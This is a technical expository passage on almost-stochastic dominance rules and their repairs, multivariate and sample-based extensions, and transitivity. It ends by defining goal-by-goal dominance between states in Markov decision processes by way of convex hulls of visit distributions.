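Unlike strict first-order rankings, almost-dominance rankings depend on the scale of the outcomes. On the original scale, "4 or 10" almost-dominates 5 with a ratio of 1/6. After the earlier relabelling of 4, 5 and 10 as 0, 6 and 10, the sure thing almost-dominates the gamble with a ratio of 2/5. Adding a constant to every outcome or multiplying them all by a positive constant leaves $\varepsilon$ and the ranking unchanged, but other relabellings can change $\varepsilon$ and even reverse the ranking.

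### Stocks, bonds and long horizons

Leshno and Levy mainly applied almost-stochastic dominance to a debate about saving. Financial advisers often tell people with a long investment horizon to hold more stocks. Many academics, including Samuelson, replied that a longer horizon doesn't by itself make stocks dominate.

In Leshno and Levy's example, stocks return 5% with probability 0.1 and 12% with probability 0.9, and bonds return 7% with probability 0.4 and 9% with probability 0.6. Returns in different periods are independent. Stocks never dominate by first order, because the worst case after any number of periods is a run of 5% returns, and that is worse than anything bonds can do. But the chance of such a run shrinks quickly, and the violation ratio shrinks with it. Leshno and Levy report these values:

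| Periods | $\varepsilon$ |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.095 |
| 2 | 0.063 |
| 5 | 0.020 |
| 10 | 0.005 |
| 50 | $5.4\times10^{-7}$ |

The returns they print give smaller values, 2/35 (about 0.057) for one period and about 0.006 for two. Perhaps they calculated the series from different returns. The ratio falls either way, and Leshno and Levy conclude that the group of investors who prefer stocks grows with the horizon until it includes nearly everyone. On this view, the advisers are right about most investors, though the academics are right that the advice doesn't hold for all of them.

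Leshno and Levy report a 1994 argument by Samuelson about investors with utility $x^\alpha/\alpha$ for some $\alpha$ below 1, a standard form in economics. If such an investor prefers stocks to bonds for one period, she prefers them for every horizon, and the same holds if she prefers bonds. Wealth after $n$ periods is a product of independent returns $R$, so expected utility is $(\mathbb{E}[R^\alpha])^n/\alpha$. Raising $\mathbb{E}[R^\alpha]$ to the power $n$ for both stocks and bonds doesn't change which is larger.

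This investor can keep preferring bonds even as $\varepsilon$ falls almost to zero, because the range of possible outcomes widens as the horizon lengthens, and her slope ratio over that range grows too. With $\alpha=-90$, which is extreme enough for her to prefer bonds in the example, her steepest slope is about 355 times her shallowest over one period's outcomes and about 126,000 times over two periods'. The printed returns allow ratios of only 16.5 and about 161, so she falls further outside the class even as the class appears to expand. A falling $\varepsilon$ therefore does not by itself show that more investors agree, because the slope limits at different horizons apply to different ranges of wealth.

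In this example, only investors with an $\alpha$ below about $-85$ prefer bonds, and such preferences are extreme. If stocks had a smaller advantage, investors with much more ordinary preferences would choose bonds, and by Samuelson's argument they would still do so at every horizon. Leshno and Levy acknowledge that such investors may never join the majority in preferring stocks, and say that whether to call these preferences reasonable or extreme is "rather subjective".

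### The second-order version and its repair

First-order almost-dominance can't rank a sure 5 against "2 or 8" at any tolerance. The means are equal, so the two areas are equal and $\varepsilon$ is exactly 1/2. To account for most people's dislike of risk, we need an almost-version of second-order dominance, which turned out to be much harder to define.

Leshno and Levy's motivating example compares a lottery that pays 9, 15, 30 or 1,000,000 with equal probability and one that pays 5, 20, 25 or 30 with equal probability. The first does not have second-order stochastic dominance over the second, however large its highest payoff, because its two lowest payoffs add up to 24 and the second's add up to 25.

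Second-order dominance requires that the accumulated gap $D(t)=\int_a^t(G-F)\,dx$ is never negative. Leshno and Levy take the area where $F$ lies above $G$ and $D$ is negative, and divide it by the whole area between $F$ and $G$. They also require $X$ to have at least as high a mean as $Y$. For their example the ratio is about one in a million. They claimed that this rule matches a class of risk-averse judges whose curvature $-u''$ is nowhere more than $1/\bar\varepsilon-1$ times its smallest value.

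Tzeng, Huang and Shih (2013), in *Revisiting Almost Second-Degree Stochastic Dominance*, found a counterexample to Leshno and Levy's rule. Let $X$ pay 2 with probability 3/4 and 5 with probability 1/4, and let $Y$ pay 1 with probability 1/4 and 3 with probability 3/4. Their means are 2.75 and 2.5. The accumulated gap rises to 1/4 at 2, falls through zero at 2.5 to $-1/4$ at 3, then returns to zero at 4 and reaches 1/4 at 5. The rule counts only the stretch from 2.5 to 3, which has area 1/4 out of a total of 5/4, a ratio of 1/5. It therefore implies that every judge whose largest curvature is at most four times her smallest should prefer $X$.

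Tzeng and colleagues constructed a decision-maker who prefers $Y$. Her curvature, $-u''(x)$, is 4 between 2.5 and 4 and 1 everywhere else, and her slope, $u'(x)$, is 1 at $b=5$. In the formula behind second-order dominance, the term $u'(b)D(b)$ is 1/4. The integral of $-u''(x)D(x)$ contributes 3/16 up to 2.5, $4\times(-3/16)$ between 2.5 and 4, and 1/8 above 4. The total is $-3/16$, and because it is negative, she prefers $Y$.

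The formula also makes the mistake visible. Curvature multiplies the accumulated gap $D$, whereas Leshno and Levy measured areas between $F$ and $G$. In the example, $D$ stays negative until 4, but their rule stops counting at 3, where $F$ drops below $G$. Tzeng and colleagues' repair is to measure the areas under $D$ itself:

$$\frac{\int\max(-D(x),0)\,dx}{\int|D(x)|\,dx}\;\le\;\bar\varepsilon\qquad\text{and}\qquad \mathbb{E}[X]\ge\mathbb{E}[Y].$$

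With this definition, the first-order proof carries over, with $-u''$ in place of $u'$ and $D$ in place of $G-F$. The condition on the means makes the extra term $u'(b)D(b)$ nonnegative. The counterexample now has a ratio of 3/8, so the repaired rule guarantees agreement only among judges for whom the largest value of $-u''$ is at most 5/3 times the smallest.

### Should second-order almost-dominance follow from first-order?

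Strict first-order dominance implies strict second-order dominance, but the repaired rule for almost-dominance doesn't preserve this implication. Guo, Zhu and colleagues (2013) show this in *A Note on Almost Stochastic Dominance* by comparing an even chance of 0 or 1 with a sure 1/3. The gamble almost-dominates at first order with a ratio of 1/3, but its ratio under the repaired second-order rule is 2/3, which is above any permitted tolerance. Leshno and Levy's original second-order rule preserves the implication because it counts only part of the first-order violation and divides by the same total. The repaired rule, however, matches a class of judges, and Guo and colleagues leave users to choose the rule whose property they value more.

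The hierarchy fails because limiting a utility function's curvature does not limit its slope. A judge with utility $x-x^2/2$ on the range from 0 to 1 has constant curvature, so she belongs to the repaired second-order class at every tolerance. But her slope falls from 1 to 0, so the first-order class excludes her at every tolerance. She prefers the sure 1/3, which gives her a utility of about 0.278, to the gamble, which gives her an expected utility of 0.25. Her objection to the gamble therefore counts under the second-order rule but not under the first-order rule. *Almost Stochastic Dominance for Most Risk-Averse Decision Makers* proposes a further second-order rule on much the same grounds, arguing that existing conditions fail to exclude extremely risk-averse utility functions.

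Limiting curvature also has the odd effect of bringing back variance, the measure of risk that Rothschild and Stiglitz rejected. Near a tolerance of 1/2, the repaired class contains only straight lines and quadratics, and a quadratic judge cares only about mean and variance. Strict second-order dominance could not rank "2 or 8" against the lottery that pays 0 with probability 1/5 and 6.25 otherwise. At any tolerance above about 0.25, the repaired rule ranks the second lottery higher because its variance is lower.

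*Generalized Almost Stochastic Dominance* (Tsetlin, Winkler and colleagues, 2015) instead starts by defining a class of judges. Its second-order class limits how much the slope and curvature of a judge's utility function can vary, with a separate tolerance for each. Every judge in this class also meets the first-order slope limit, so first-order almost-dominance implies second-order almost-dominance.

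With both limits in force, the test usually needs numerical work. It becomes simple if we drop the curvature limit and keep all risk-averse judges whose slope ratio is at most $1/\bar\varepsilon-1$. A risk-averse judge's slope can only fall as outcomes improve. She can't be steep just where $X$ does badly, because she must then be at least as steep everywhere below. The most troublesome judges therefore have a steep slope $M$ up to some point $t$ and a shallow slope $m$ afterwards, and the difference in their expected utilities is

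$$M\,D(t)+m\,\bigl(D(b)-D(t)\bigr).$$

Let $d$ be the deepest deficit, meaning the largest value of $-D(t)$, and suppose it is positive. Since $D(b)$ is the difference in means, all these judges accept $X$ exactly when

$$\frac{d}{\mathbb{E}[X]-\mathbb{E}[Y]+2d}\;\le\;\bar\varepsilon.$$

For Tzeng and colleagues' pair, $d$ and the difference in means are both 1/4, so the ratio is 1/3. The first-order ratio for the same pair is 2/5, so knowing that judges are risk-averse does help here. In the table comparing the four rules, the 1/5 comes from Tzeng and colleagues, the first-order 1/3 and the 2/3 come from Guo and colleagues, and the rest follow from the definitions.

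| Ranking | First order | Second order, Leshno and Levy | Second order, Tzeng and colleagues | Risk-averse with slope limit, Tsetlin and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "4 or 10" above 5 | 1/6 | 1/6 | 1/9 | 1/6 |
| "2 or 5" above "1 or 3" (Tzeng's pair) | 2/5 | 1/5 | 3/8 | 1/3 |
| "0 or 1" above 1/3 (Guo's pair) | 1/3 | 1/3 | 2/3 (fails) | 1/3 |

In *Revisiting generalized almost stochastic dominance*, Chang, Liu and Hung (2018) object that Tsetlin and colleagues define their rule by utility functions, which nobody observes, and that the general version needs numerical methods. Their alternative replaces the single deepest deficit with the total area where $F$ lies above $G$ while $D$ is negative. They claim that it exactly matches the risk-averse judges with limited slopes.

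Chang and colleagues' claim that the condition is necessary seems to be wrong. Their proof uses a judge whose slope becomes steeper where the violation begins, and such a judge isn't risk-averse. For example, one lottery pays 1, 5, 5 or 11 with equal probability, and another pays 2, 4, 6 or 8. Here $D$ falls to $-1/4$ twice and recovers in between. Their rule adds the two deficits and gives a ratio of 1/3, which covers slope ratios up to 2. But the deepest-deficit ratio is 1/4, which implies that every risk-averse judge with a slope ratio up to 3 finds the first lottery at least as good. Their rule is safe to use, but it fails to rank some pairs on which these judges agree.

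The tests above assume that the utility function's slope decreases, so risk-seeking judges need a separate version. *Generalized almost stochastic dominance* includes one that applies to convex utility functions and similarly relaxes the increasing convex order.

### Choosing the tolerance, and the word "most"

None of these theorems gives a value for $\bar\varepsilon$. Leshno and Levy call it subjective and suggest an experiment to find one. Subjects would choose between the lottery on 9, 15, 30 and a top prize and the lottery on 5, 20, 25 and 30. The top prize would start low, at 50 for example, and rise until 95% of subjects chose the first lottery. The violation ratio at that prize would be $\bar\varepsilon$. Under their second-order definition, the ratio is already about 0.03 at a top prize of 50.

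Levy, Leshno and Leibovitch (2010), in *Economically relevant preferences for all observed epsilon*, later used the choices of 400 subjects to define a set of "economically relevant" preferences, those that people actually have, and decision rules to match. They started from pairs of prospects in which every subject chooses the same one, but neither strict dominance nor the mean-variance rule can rank the two. They describe the results as very robust, almost unaffected by the size of the outcomes or the structure of the prospects.

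That robustness matters because a choice between two lotteries gives only limited information about the slopes of a person's utility function. If an expected-utility maximiser refuses "4 or 10" in favour of 5, her slope ratio must be above 5, but accepting "4 or 10" doesn't imply a ratio below 5. The judge with utility $-1/x$ takes "4 or 10" over 5, but she prefers "4.1 or 9.5" to "4 or 10", even though the violation ratio is 1/6 in both cases. The second pair has its violation where her utility function is steepest and its compensation where it is shallowest. A tolerance estimated from one kind of lottery could therefore fail for another kind, unless people's choices are as regular as Levy and colleagues report.

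Guo, Wong and Zhu (2013), in *Make Almost Stochastic Dominance really Almost*, describe a way of using such data, adapted from Levy and colleagues. The user finds the largest violation that each subject in a group will tolerate, and accepts a ranking only if its actual violation is smaller than the most cautious subject's limit. They also allow the user to fix a small tolerance in advance, such as 5%, and they develop a statistical test of whether a violation estimated from samples stays within it.

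Guo and colleagues argue that with a small tolerance, the permitted class comes close to the full class of utility functions, so most investors will belong to it. This doesn't follow. The class does grow as the tolerance shrinks, but a larger set of functions need not contain a larger share of people. That share depends on how people are distributed over utility functions, which we can't infer from the size of the set. Leshno and Levy's theorem uses "most decision makers" as a name for a set of functions with limited slopes. They are fairly open about this, and write that if the investor who wants only one dollar exists, she is simply not in the group they call "most".

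The excluded functions include some that are standard in economics, such as logarithmic utility. On any range of outcomes that reaches down to 0, a judge with logarithmic utility is outside the class at every tolerance, because her slope grows without limit there. Whether she belongs to "most" therefore depends on the baseline from which outcomes are measured. If the outcomes in the million-dollar case were her total wealth, she would take the sure dollar, since any chance of ending with nothing is infinitely bad for her. If she already had 1,000 dollars, her steepest slope would be only about 1,000 times her shallowest, far below the limit of about 99 million for this pair, and she would take the gamble.

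Experiments can replace the label with a count of actual people. The 95% in Leshno and Levy's proposed experiment would be a majority of its subjects, and the later study had 400 subjects. The subjects' choices are evidence about how the population they came from chooses among the kinds of prospects they faced.

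## Later relaxations and which of them are consistent orderings

First-order almost-dominance limits the slope of the utility function in both directions, so it excludes both the judge who cares only about the first dollar and the judge who cares only about the jackpot, even if a user has doubts about only one of them. Later relaxations limit other features of the utility function, extend the rules to lotteries with several outcomes at once, or keep every judge and change the lotteries. The examples below without a named source follow from the definitions.

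### Between first and second order

Second-order dominance assumes that people dislike every risk. Müller, Scarsini and colleagues (2017), in *Between First- and Second-Order Stochastic Dominance*, regard most decision-makers as mostly risk-averse, but point out that someone with a target to reach may welcome some gambles. They therefore define a continuum of rules. For a number $\kappa$ between 0 and 1, the class contains every increasing $u$ with

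$$\kappa\,u'(y)\le u'(x)\quad\text{whenever }x\le y.$$

A judge's utility function may become steeper as outcomes improve, but its slope at any outcome can be at most $1/\kappa$ times its slope at any worse outcome. Setting $\kappa=1$ prevents the slope from rising at all, which gives second-order dominance, while $\kappa=0$ removes the limit and gives first-order dominance.

The test compares areas, as in almost-dominance, but at every cut-off instead of only at the end. With $F$ and $G$ the cumulative distributions of $X$ and $Y$, let

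$$C(t)=\int_a^t\max(F-G,0)\,dx,\qquad P(t)=\int_a^t\max(G-F,0)\,dx.$$

$X$ dominates $Y$ at level $\kappa$ if $C(t)\le\kappa P(t)$ for every $t$. If this fails at some $t$, consider a judge whose slope up to $t$ is 1 where $F$ lies above $G$ and $\kappa$ elsewhere, and is 0 beyond $t$. She belongs to the class, and the difference in her expected utilities is $\kappa P(t)-C(t)$, which is negative, so she objects. Now suppose the test holds everywhere and $\kappa$ is positive. For any judge in the class, let $m(x)$ be her shallowest slope up to $x$. Her slope at $x$ lies between $m(x)$ and $m(x)/\kappa$, so the difference in her expected utilities is at least

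$$\int_a^b m(x)\,d\!\left[P(x)-\tfrac{1}{\kappa}C(x)\right].$$

This can't be negative, because the bracket starts at 0 and never falls below it, and $m$ never rises.

A sure 5 dominates an even chance of 2 or 7 at any $\kappa$ of at least 2/3. Measured by the area between the cumulative distributions, the sure 5 gains 1.5 between 2 and 5 and loses 1 between 5 and 7. A mild risk-seeker whose utility is linear except that its slope rises by half at 5 is indifferent between the two.

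The rule never ranks a gamble above an option whose worst outcome is better. For example, "4 or 10" does not dominate 5 at any $\kappa$, because at $t=5$ it has lost area and gained none. More generally, the continuum never ranks a pair that second-order dominance leaves unranked. The continuum suits someone who finds first-order dominance too strict but isn't willing to drop every judge who likes some risk.

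Mao, Wang and Zhao (2026) point out that there is more than one way to fill the gap between the two orders. Huang and colleagues (2020) set a lower limit on risk aversion, $-u''/u'\ge 1-1/c$, for a number $c$ between 0 and 1. Mao and Wang (2022), in *Fractional Stochastic Dominance in Rank-dependent Utility and Cumulative Prospect Theory*, explain that this gives the same order as replacing each outcome $x$ by $e^{(1/c-1)x}$ and applying ordinary second-order dominance. They prove that no such rescaling reproduces the slope version.

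The exponential version is easier to compute, but its rankings depend on the unit of measurement. At $c=1/2$ it does not rank a sure 5 against "2 or 7", because $e^5\approx148$ is below the gamble's average of about 552. In units ten times as large, the same choice is a sure 0.5 against "0.2 or 0.7", and the sure 0.5 dominates because $e^{0.5}\approx1.649$ is above the gamble's average of about 1.618. The slope version gives 2/3 in either unit.

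### Several attributes at once

Strict dominance is very hard to achieve for the many choices that affect several things at once, such as the cost, speed and safety of a journey. For instance, Müller and Wiesel note that strict dominance can rank two multivariate normal distributions only if both have the same variances and covariances.

In a 2025 paper, Müller, Scarsini and colleagues extended the slope limit to this setting. Their class contains every utility function whose slope in each attribute stays between $\kappa$ and 1:

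$$\kappa\le\frac{\partial u}{\partial x_i}\le1\quad\text{for every attribute }i.$$

To any judge, one more unit of any attribute is therefore worth at most $1/\kappa$ times as much as one more unit of any other, wherever the judge starts. The rule excludes judges who care about only one attribute. It also requires a scale on which a unit of speed and a unit of safety are roughly comparable.

That paper could only show that certain values of $\kappa$ were large enough. Müller and Wiesel found how to calculate the smallest one exactly, as did Light (2026), in *Tractable Relaxations of Multivariate Stochastic Dominance via Optimal Transport and CVaR*, working independently. Both use *optimal transport*, the mathematics of moving one distribution onto another at the least cost. A transport plan here is a coupling of $X$ and $Y$, and its cost is the average amount by which $X$ falls short of $Y$,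 summed over the attributes:

$$L=\min_{\text{couplings}}\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_i\max(Y_i-X_i,0)\right],\qquad \Delta=\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_iX_i\right]-\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_iY_i\right].$$

If $\Delta$ isn't negative, the smallest $\kappa$ at which $X$ dominates $Y$ is

$$\kappa^*=\frac{L}{\Delta+L},$$

with $\kappa^*=0$ if both $L$ and $\Delta$ are 0. With a single attribute, $L$ is the contrary area $C$ and $\Delta$ is $P-C$, so the formula reduces to $C/P$.

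Gains minus losses equal $\Delta$ under every coupling. The coupling with the smallest losses therefore has the smallest ratio of losses to gains, so one calculation covers every $\kappa$. A judge in the class values each unit of gain at $\kappa$ or more and each unit of loss at 1 or less, so her expected utility for $X$ exceeds that for $Y$ by at least $\kappa(\Delta+L)-L$. This is at least 0 when $\kappa\ge\kappa^*$. For smaller $\kappa$, some judge in the class prefers $Y$, by a duality theorem.

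Suppose $X$ gives the scores (2,2) or (0,0), and $Y$ gives (1,0) or (0,1), each at even odds. $X$ first-order dominates $Y$ on each score taken separately. But half the time $X$ yields nothing, while $Y$ always yields a total of 1. Here $L=1/2$ and $\Delta=1$, so $\kappa^*=1/3$. Someone who values the first unit of the total score more than three times as much as any further unit will choose $Y$.

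Müller and Wiesel apply the formula to sunshine in Rome and the German town of Siegen. Each day is an outcome with 24 attributes, the solar radiation in each hour. The earlier method had shown only that Rome dominates at $\kappa=0.525$ for 2020, which allows one hour's sunshine to be worth at most about 1.9 times another's. The formula gives exact values of $\kappa$ between 0.11 and 0.16 for 2004 to 2024, so the ranking holds even for people who value some hours six times as much as others.

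They also prove that $\kappa^*$ is stable under small errors in the data, which strict dominance isn't. If $X$ dominates $Y$ at level $\kappa$, and one of the two distributions moves by a transport distance of at most $h$, where $h\le\Delta$, then dominance still holds at level

$$\kappa+(1-\kappa)\frac{h}{\Delta}.$$

For "4 or 10" against 5, $\kappa^*$ is 0.2 and $\Delta$ is 2. Lowering the 4 to 3.8 moves the gamble by 0.1 on average and raises $\kappa^*$ to 0.24, the most the formula allows.

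Light's version, *compensated dominance*, gives the user more freedom to define a loss. The user picks a set of scores, each an increasing function of the attributes, and limits expected losses in those scores to a fraction $\kappa$ of expected gains. If the scores are the attributes themselves, this is the rule above. With one attribute, it is the continuum between first and second order if each score records only whether the outcome has exceeded a threshold and the test is repeated for thresholds up to every cut-off.

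### Limiting the weight on any one test

Strict first-order dominance requires passing a test at every threshold. Equivalently, every weighted average of the test results must be favourable, including one that puts all its weight on the worst result. Light's *reference-weighted dominance* keeps the tests but excludes averages with such lopsided weights.

In its simplest form, the user assigns a reference weight $w_j$ to each test and two constants, $k$ below 1 and $K$ of at least 1. The permitted weightings $\pi$ add up to 1 and satisfy

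$$k\,w_j\le\pi_j\le K\,w_j\quad\text{for every test }j.$$

$X$ dominates $Y$ if $X$ does at least as well as $Y$ under every permitted weighting, so we only have to check the weighting least favorable to $X$. To find it, we give each test its minimum weight, sort the tests from worst to best for $X$, and add the remaining weight to the worst ones first, raising each to its maximum before moving to the next. With $k=0$, the result is $X$'s average advantage over the worst $1/K$ of the reference weight. At $K=20$, for example, $X$ has to do at least as well as $Y$ on average over its worst 5% of tests, measured by reference weight. Finance uses the same calculation, called conditional value-at-risk, to average the worst losses on a portfolio.

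With equal reference weight on all thresholds from 4 to 10, the gamble "4 or 10" is behind 5 by 1/2 on the lowest sixth of thresholds and ahead by 1/2 on the rest. Its lead averages exactly zero over the worst third of thresholds, so with $k=0$ it dominates whenever $K$ is at most 3. Setting $K=3$ admits every judge whose utility slope never exceeds three times its average between 4 and 10. These include the judge with utility $\min(x,7)$, whom almost-dominance excludes at every tolerance.

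The rule can keep judges who stop caring beyond some point, but the user must say how much each test matters. In Light's example from poverty research, each test pairs a poverty line for household spending with one for children's height for their age, and compares either the share of the population below both lines or the share below at least one. He suggests equal reference weights because there is no reason to favour any of these tests. The weights are harder to defend where there is no such natural list of tests. The same method could limit how heavily any single goal counts in a comparison of states.

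Hu and Stepanyan's earlier *Reference-Based Almost Stochastic Dominance Rules with Application in Risk-Averse Optimization* (2018) builds a rule around one person's utility function. The rule requires all utility functions within a certain distance of hers to agree, and the largest distance at which the ranking still holds is recorded. This works well if there is a particular person to ask, which Light's reference weights don't require.

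### Evidence from samples

Light tried both of his rules on data from Olist, a Brazilian online marketplace. He ranked sellers by how promptly they had handed parcels to carriers before 2018, then compared orders from the fastest and slowest quarters of sellers in the first half of 2018. The fastest group had 6,128 orders and the slowest had 5,545, and he reweighted them to make the groups similar in product mix and timing. Each order has eight outcomes, covering delivery speed, lateness and customer reviews.

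The better sellers had higher averages on all four service measures that Light builds from these outcomes, but strict dominance still failed because the share of their orders below one threshold for carrier speed was about half a percentage point higher than the worse sellers' share. Compensated dominance over the eight outcomes holds for $\kappa \geq 0.00036$. Every judge therefore prefers the better sellers as long as the judge's slopes, relative to Light's weights for the outcomes, differ by a factor of no more than about 2,750.

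For reference-weighted dominance, Light used 23 events in which one or more service measures are low. Only one event counted against the better sellers, by less than a tenth of a percentage point, and the ranking held as long as no weighting could put more than about 98% of its weight on that event. The violation is tiny partly because Light picked the groups to make dominance likely, but it shows how small a violation can defeat the strict rule.

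They also describe one sample, and a sample may mislead. Song and Sun (2025), in *Almost Dominance*, construct confidence intervals for violation ratios by resampling the data, a method whose accuracy rests on large-sample approximations. Light instead proves a guarantee for samples of any size. He calculates $L$ and $\Delta$ from two independent samples of sizes $N_X$ and $N_Y$, then makes both less favourable by a safety margin. If replacing one observation can change each estimate by at most $c/N$, where $N$ is the size of its sample, the margin is

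$$c\,\sqrt{\frac{\log(2/\delta)}{2}\left(\frac{1}{N_X}+\frac{1}{N_Y}\right)}.$$

With probability at least $1-\delta$, the true $\kappa^*$ is at most the value computed from these adjusted figures. The bound holds for all values of $\kappa$ simultaneously, and the margin has no separate term that grows with the number of attributes.

However, the guarantee is cautious, and by its standard a very small estimated $\kappa$ is much weaker evidence than it looks. It doesn't apply directly to the Olist orders, because they are reweighted. But suppose two independent samples of the same sizes had produced the same estimates for the four service measures. Here $c$ is at most 1, and the margin at 95% confidence is about 0.025. Since $\Delta$ is only about 0.061, the guaranteed $\kappa$ would be 0.41, against an estimate of 0.00025. Lowering the guaranteed $\kappa$ to 0.01 would take roughly ten million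 orders in each group.

For reference-weighted dominance, the margin also depends on how far a weighting may differ from the reference. With $k=0$ and 95% confidence, raising $K$ from 1 to 20 increases the margin by about 41%. As $K$ grows without limit, the rule approaches strict dominance, but the margin also grows without limit and the guarantee becomes useless.

### Adding background risk

Adding an independent risk to both gambles can also rank more pairs without excluding any judge. People rarely face a gamble on its own, since their health, job and house are uncertain too. Pomatto, Strack and Tamuz (2020), in *Stochastic Dominance Under Independent Noise*, show that if $X$ has a higher mean than $Y$, some independent risk $Z$ makes $X+Z$ strictly dominate $Y+Z$ by first order. If the means are equal and $X$ has a lower variance, some independent $Z$ gives second-order dominance instead.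 For any finite set of gambles with different means and finite moments, a single $Z$ can rank them all by their means.

The connection with almost-dominance is close. If $Z$ has density $h$, then the gap between the two cumulative distributions at $t$, after adding the noise, is

$$\int_a^b h(t-x)\,\bigl(G(x)-F(x)\bigr)\,dx.$$

This is the formula for a difference in expected utility, with $h(t-x)$ in place of the slope $u'(x)$. A judge who cares only about exceeding $t$ has an extreme utility function, but with noise she compares $X$ and $Y$ as though her utility rose gradually. If $h$ never varies by more than a factor of $P/C$ over any interval the length of the range of outcomes, Leshno and Levy's condition holds at every $t$, and $X+Z$ dominates $Y+Z$.

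Normally distributed noise doesn't always work, however large its variance, because its density at two points a fixed distance apart can differ by an unlimited factor far out in the tails. Pomatto and colleagues therefore mix normal noise with a small chance of an extra, thick-tailed disturbance. In one example, they find that a background risk with a standard deviation of about 3,500 dollars is enough to make a small favourable gamble stochastically dominate not gambling. They consider a risk of that size plausible, given the risks of unemployment or changing house prices.

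Laplace noise is symmetric, and its density falls by a constant proportion per unit of distance from its centre. Laplace noise with a standard deviation of about 2.1 is enough for "4 or 10" to dominate 5.

Tarsney (2020), in *Exceeding Expectations*, uses results of this kind to defend strict dominance as a general theory of rational choice. He argues that anyone who cares about the total value in the world will be very uncertain about it whatever she does, and that this uncertainty makes many options with higher expected value dominant. This happens much less readily when the advantage depends on a tiny chance of an enormous payoff. Suppose one option gives a one-in-a-million chance of a huge prize and the other gives 1 for certain. With Laplace noise, the gamble can't dominate unless the noise has a scale of about a million, however large the prize is. Tarsney counts this in favour of his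 theory, since we seem to be allowed to decline such bets.

This approach makes an assumption about noise in the world instead of about judges. The noise must be independent of the choice, wide enough and usually thick-tailed. It must also be unbounded if the option with the higher mean has a lower minimum or a lower maximum. When rewards lie between 0 and 1, so does attainable value, and it isn't obvious what adding unbounded noise to it would represent.

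### Scores and orderings

Researchers have also proposed many measures of how far a pair of lotteries is from dominance. Müller and Wiesel warn that a rule accepting every pair that scores below some threshold on such a measure may not be a consistent ordering.

Their example concerns a score proposed by del Barrio and colleagues (2018), which Rioux and colleagues (2024) extended to several attributes. It matches the two lotteries percentile by percentile, squares every difference, and reports the share of the total that counts against dominance. We can describe the example with 100 equally likely tickets:

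- Lottery A has 20 tickets for each of the prizes 10, 20, 30, 40 and 50.
- Lottery B changes A by lowering one of the 10s to 9 and raising ten of the 50s to 51.
- Lottery C changes B by lowering the 9 to 8 and raising ten of the 40s to 41.

From A to B, one ticket loses 1 and ten tickets gain 1, so the score is 1/11. From B to C, the score is again 1/11. From A to C, one ticket loses 2 and twenty tickets gain 1. Squaring turns the loss of 2 into 4, so the score is 4/24, or 1/6. With a threshold of 1/10, B ranks above A and C above B, but C doesn't rank above A.

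Squaring causes the trouble because both losses fall on the same ticket and together count four times as much as one of them, while the gains fall on different tickets and their squares just add up. The original violation ratio doesn't square, so the loss from A to C is 2 and the gain is 20, which gives 2/22, or 1/11 again. More generally, $L$ for the direct step from A to C is never more than the sum of the losses for the two smaller steps, and the differences in means add up exactly. Müller and Wiesel use these two facts to prove that their rule is transitive for any fixed $\kappa$.

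Any rule defined by a fixed class of utility functions is also transitive. If every judge whose utility function is in the class finds C at least as good as B, and B at least as good as A, then every such judge finds C at least as good as A. No fixed class can therefore reproduce the squared rule at that threshold. The continuum between first and second order, compensated dominance and reference-weighted dominance are all defined by fixed classes. So is strict dominance with a given background risk, since adding the same noise to every lottery replaces each judge's utility function with a smoother one.

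This argument applies only if the settings stay the same for every pair. If a user picks new reference weights for each comparison, or a larger $\kappa$ whenever a pair is hard to rank, the class changes between comparisons.

Distance thresholds have a similar weakness, because the ranking they produce isn't transitive. Dentcheva and Yi measure how far a lottery is from the nearest one that dominates a benchmark by second order. If we accepted any distance up to 0.1, a sure 9.9 would pass against a sure 10, and a sure 9.8 would pass against 9.9, but 9.8 would fail against 10. Dentcheva and Yi instead add the distance as a penalty to an optimisation problem whose benchmark may be out of reach, so that the solution comes as close to dominance as the other aims allow. This involves only one benchmark, so it doesn't need a transitive ranking.

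## The ordering of states that every goal accepts

First-order dominance ranks one lottery above another only if every judge agrees. To carry the rule over to states, we put goals in the place of judges. A state $s$ *dominates* a state $s'$ *goal by goal* if an agent in $s$ can do at least as well as an agent in $s'$, whatever the goal:

$$A_R(s,\gamma)\;\ge\;A_R(s',\gamma)\qquad\text{for every goal }R.$$

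"Every goal" means every way of assigning rewards to states, however odd.

This rule compares the two states one goal at a time, so different goals don't need a common unit. If we multiply one goal's rewards by a thousand, that goal largely determines the average in POWER, but the order of the two states under that goal stays the same. Adding a constant to all of a goal's rewards changes both attainable values equally, so we can assume without loss of generality that rewards lie between 0 and 1.

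State $s$ dominates $s'$ exactly when $s$ has at least as much POWER under every reference distribution, so the rule doesn't require choosing one. If $s$ dominates $s'$, the difference between them is nonnegative for every goal, so its average under any distribution is nonnegative too. Conversely, if $s'$ is better than $s$ for even one goal, the distribution that puts all its weight on that goal gives $s'$ more POWER. Dominance is also transitive, like any unanimity rule.

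### A geometric test

We can't check infinitely many goals one by one, but there is an equivalent test that doesn't mention goals. How well a policy serves a goal depends only on how much time the agent spends in each state. Turner and colleagues record this in a *visit distribution*, the discounted number of visits to each state. If we leave out the starting moment and rescale, as for attainable value, policy $\pi$ gives each state $x$ the weight

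$$d^{\pi}_s(x)=(1-\gamma)\sum_{t=1}^{\infty}\gamma^{t-1}\Pr{}_{\pi}(s_t=x\mid s_0=s).$$

These weights add up to 1, and the attainable value of $s$ is the highest weighted average $\sum_x d^\pi_s(x)R(x)$ that any policy achieves. Let $H(s)$ be the *convex hull* of the visit distributions achievable from $s$, the set of all their mixtures. (The agent can achieve a mixture by choosing a policy at random at the start.) Then $s$ dominates $s'$ goal by goal exactly when $H(s)$ contains $H(s')$.

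The easy direction is that if $H(s)$ contains $H(s')$, the attainable value at $s$ is at least as high as at $s'$ for every goal. A mixture's average reward is an average of its components' rewards, so it can't exceed the highest of them. Attainable value is therefore the maximum over the whole hull, and the maximum over $H(s)$ is at least the maximum over any set it contains.

For the other direction, suppose that some $d^*$ in $H(s')$ lies outside $H(s)$. With finitely many states and actions, we only need finitely many policies, so $H(s)$ is a closed and bounded convex set. The separating hyperplane theorem then guarantees a flat surface with $d^*$ strictly on one side and all of $H(s)$ on the other. A flat surface is the set of points at which some weighted sum has a fixed value, and we can read the weights as a reward function $R$. With the sign chosen suitably,

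$$\sum_x d^*(x)R(x)\;>\;\sum_x d(x)R(x)\qquad\text{for every }d\text{ in }H(s).$$

This $R$ is a goal for which $s'$ has more attainable value, so $s$ does not dominate $s'$.

An example from Turner and colleagues shows why the test uses hulls instead of the visit distributions themselves. An agent that can stay in either of two neighbouring states can also alternate between them. Alternating is a mixture of the two ways of staying put, so no goal makes it better than both, and an agent that lost the ability to alternate would lose no power.

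### Leaving out the starting state

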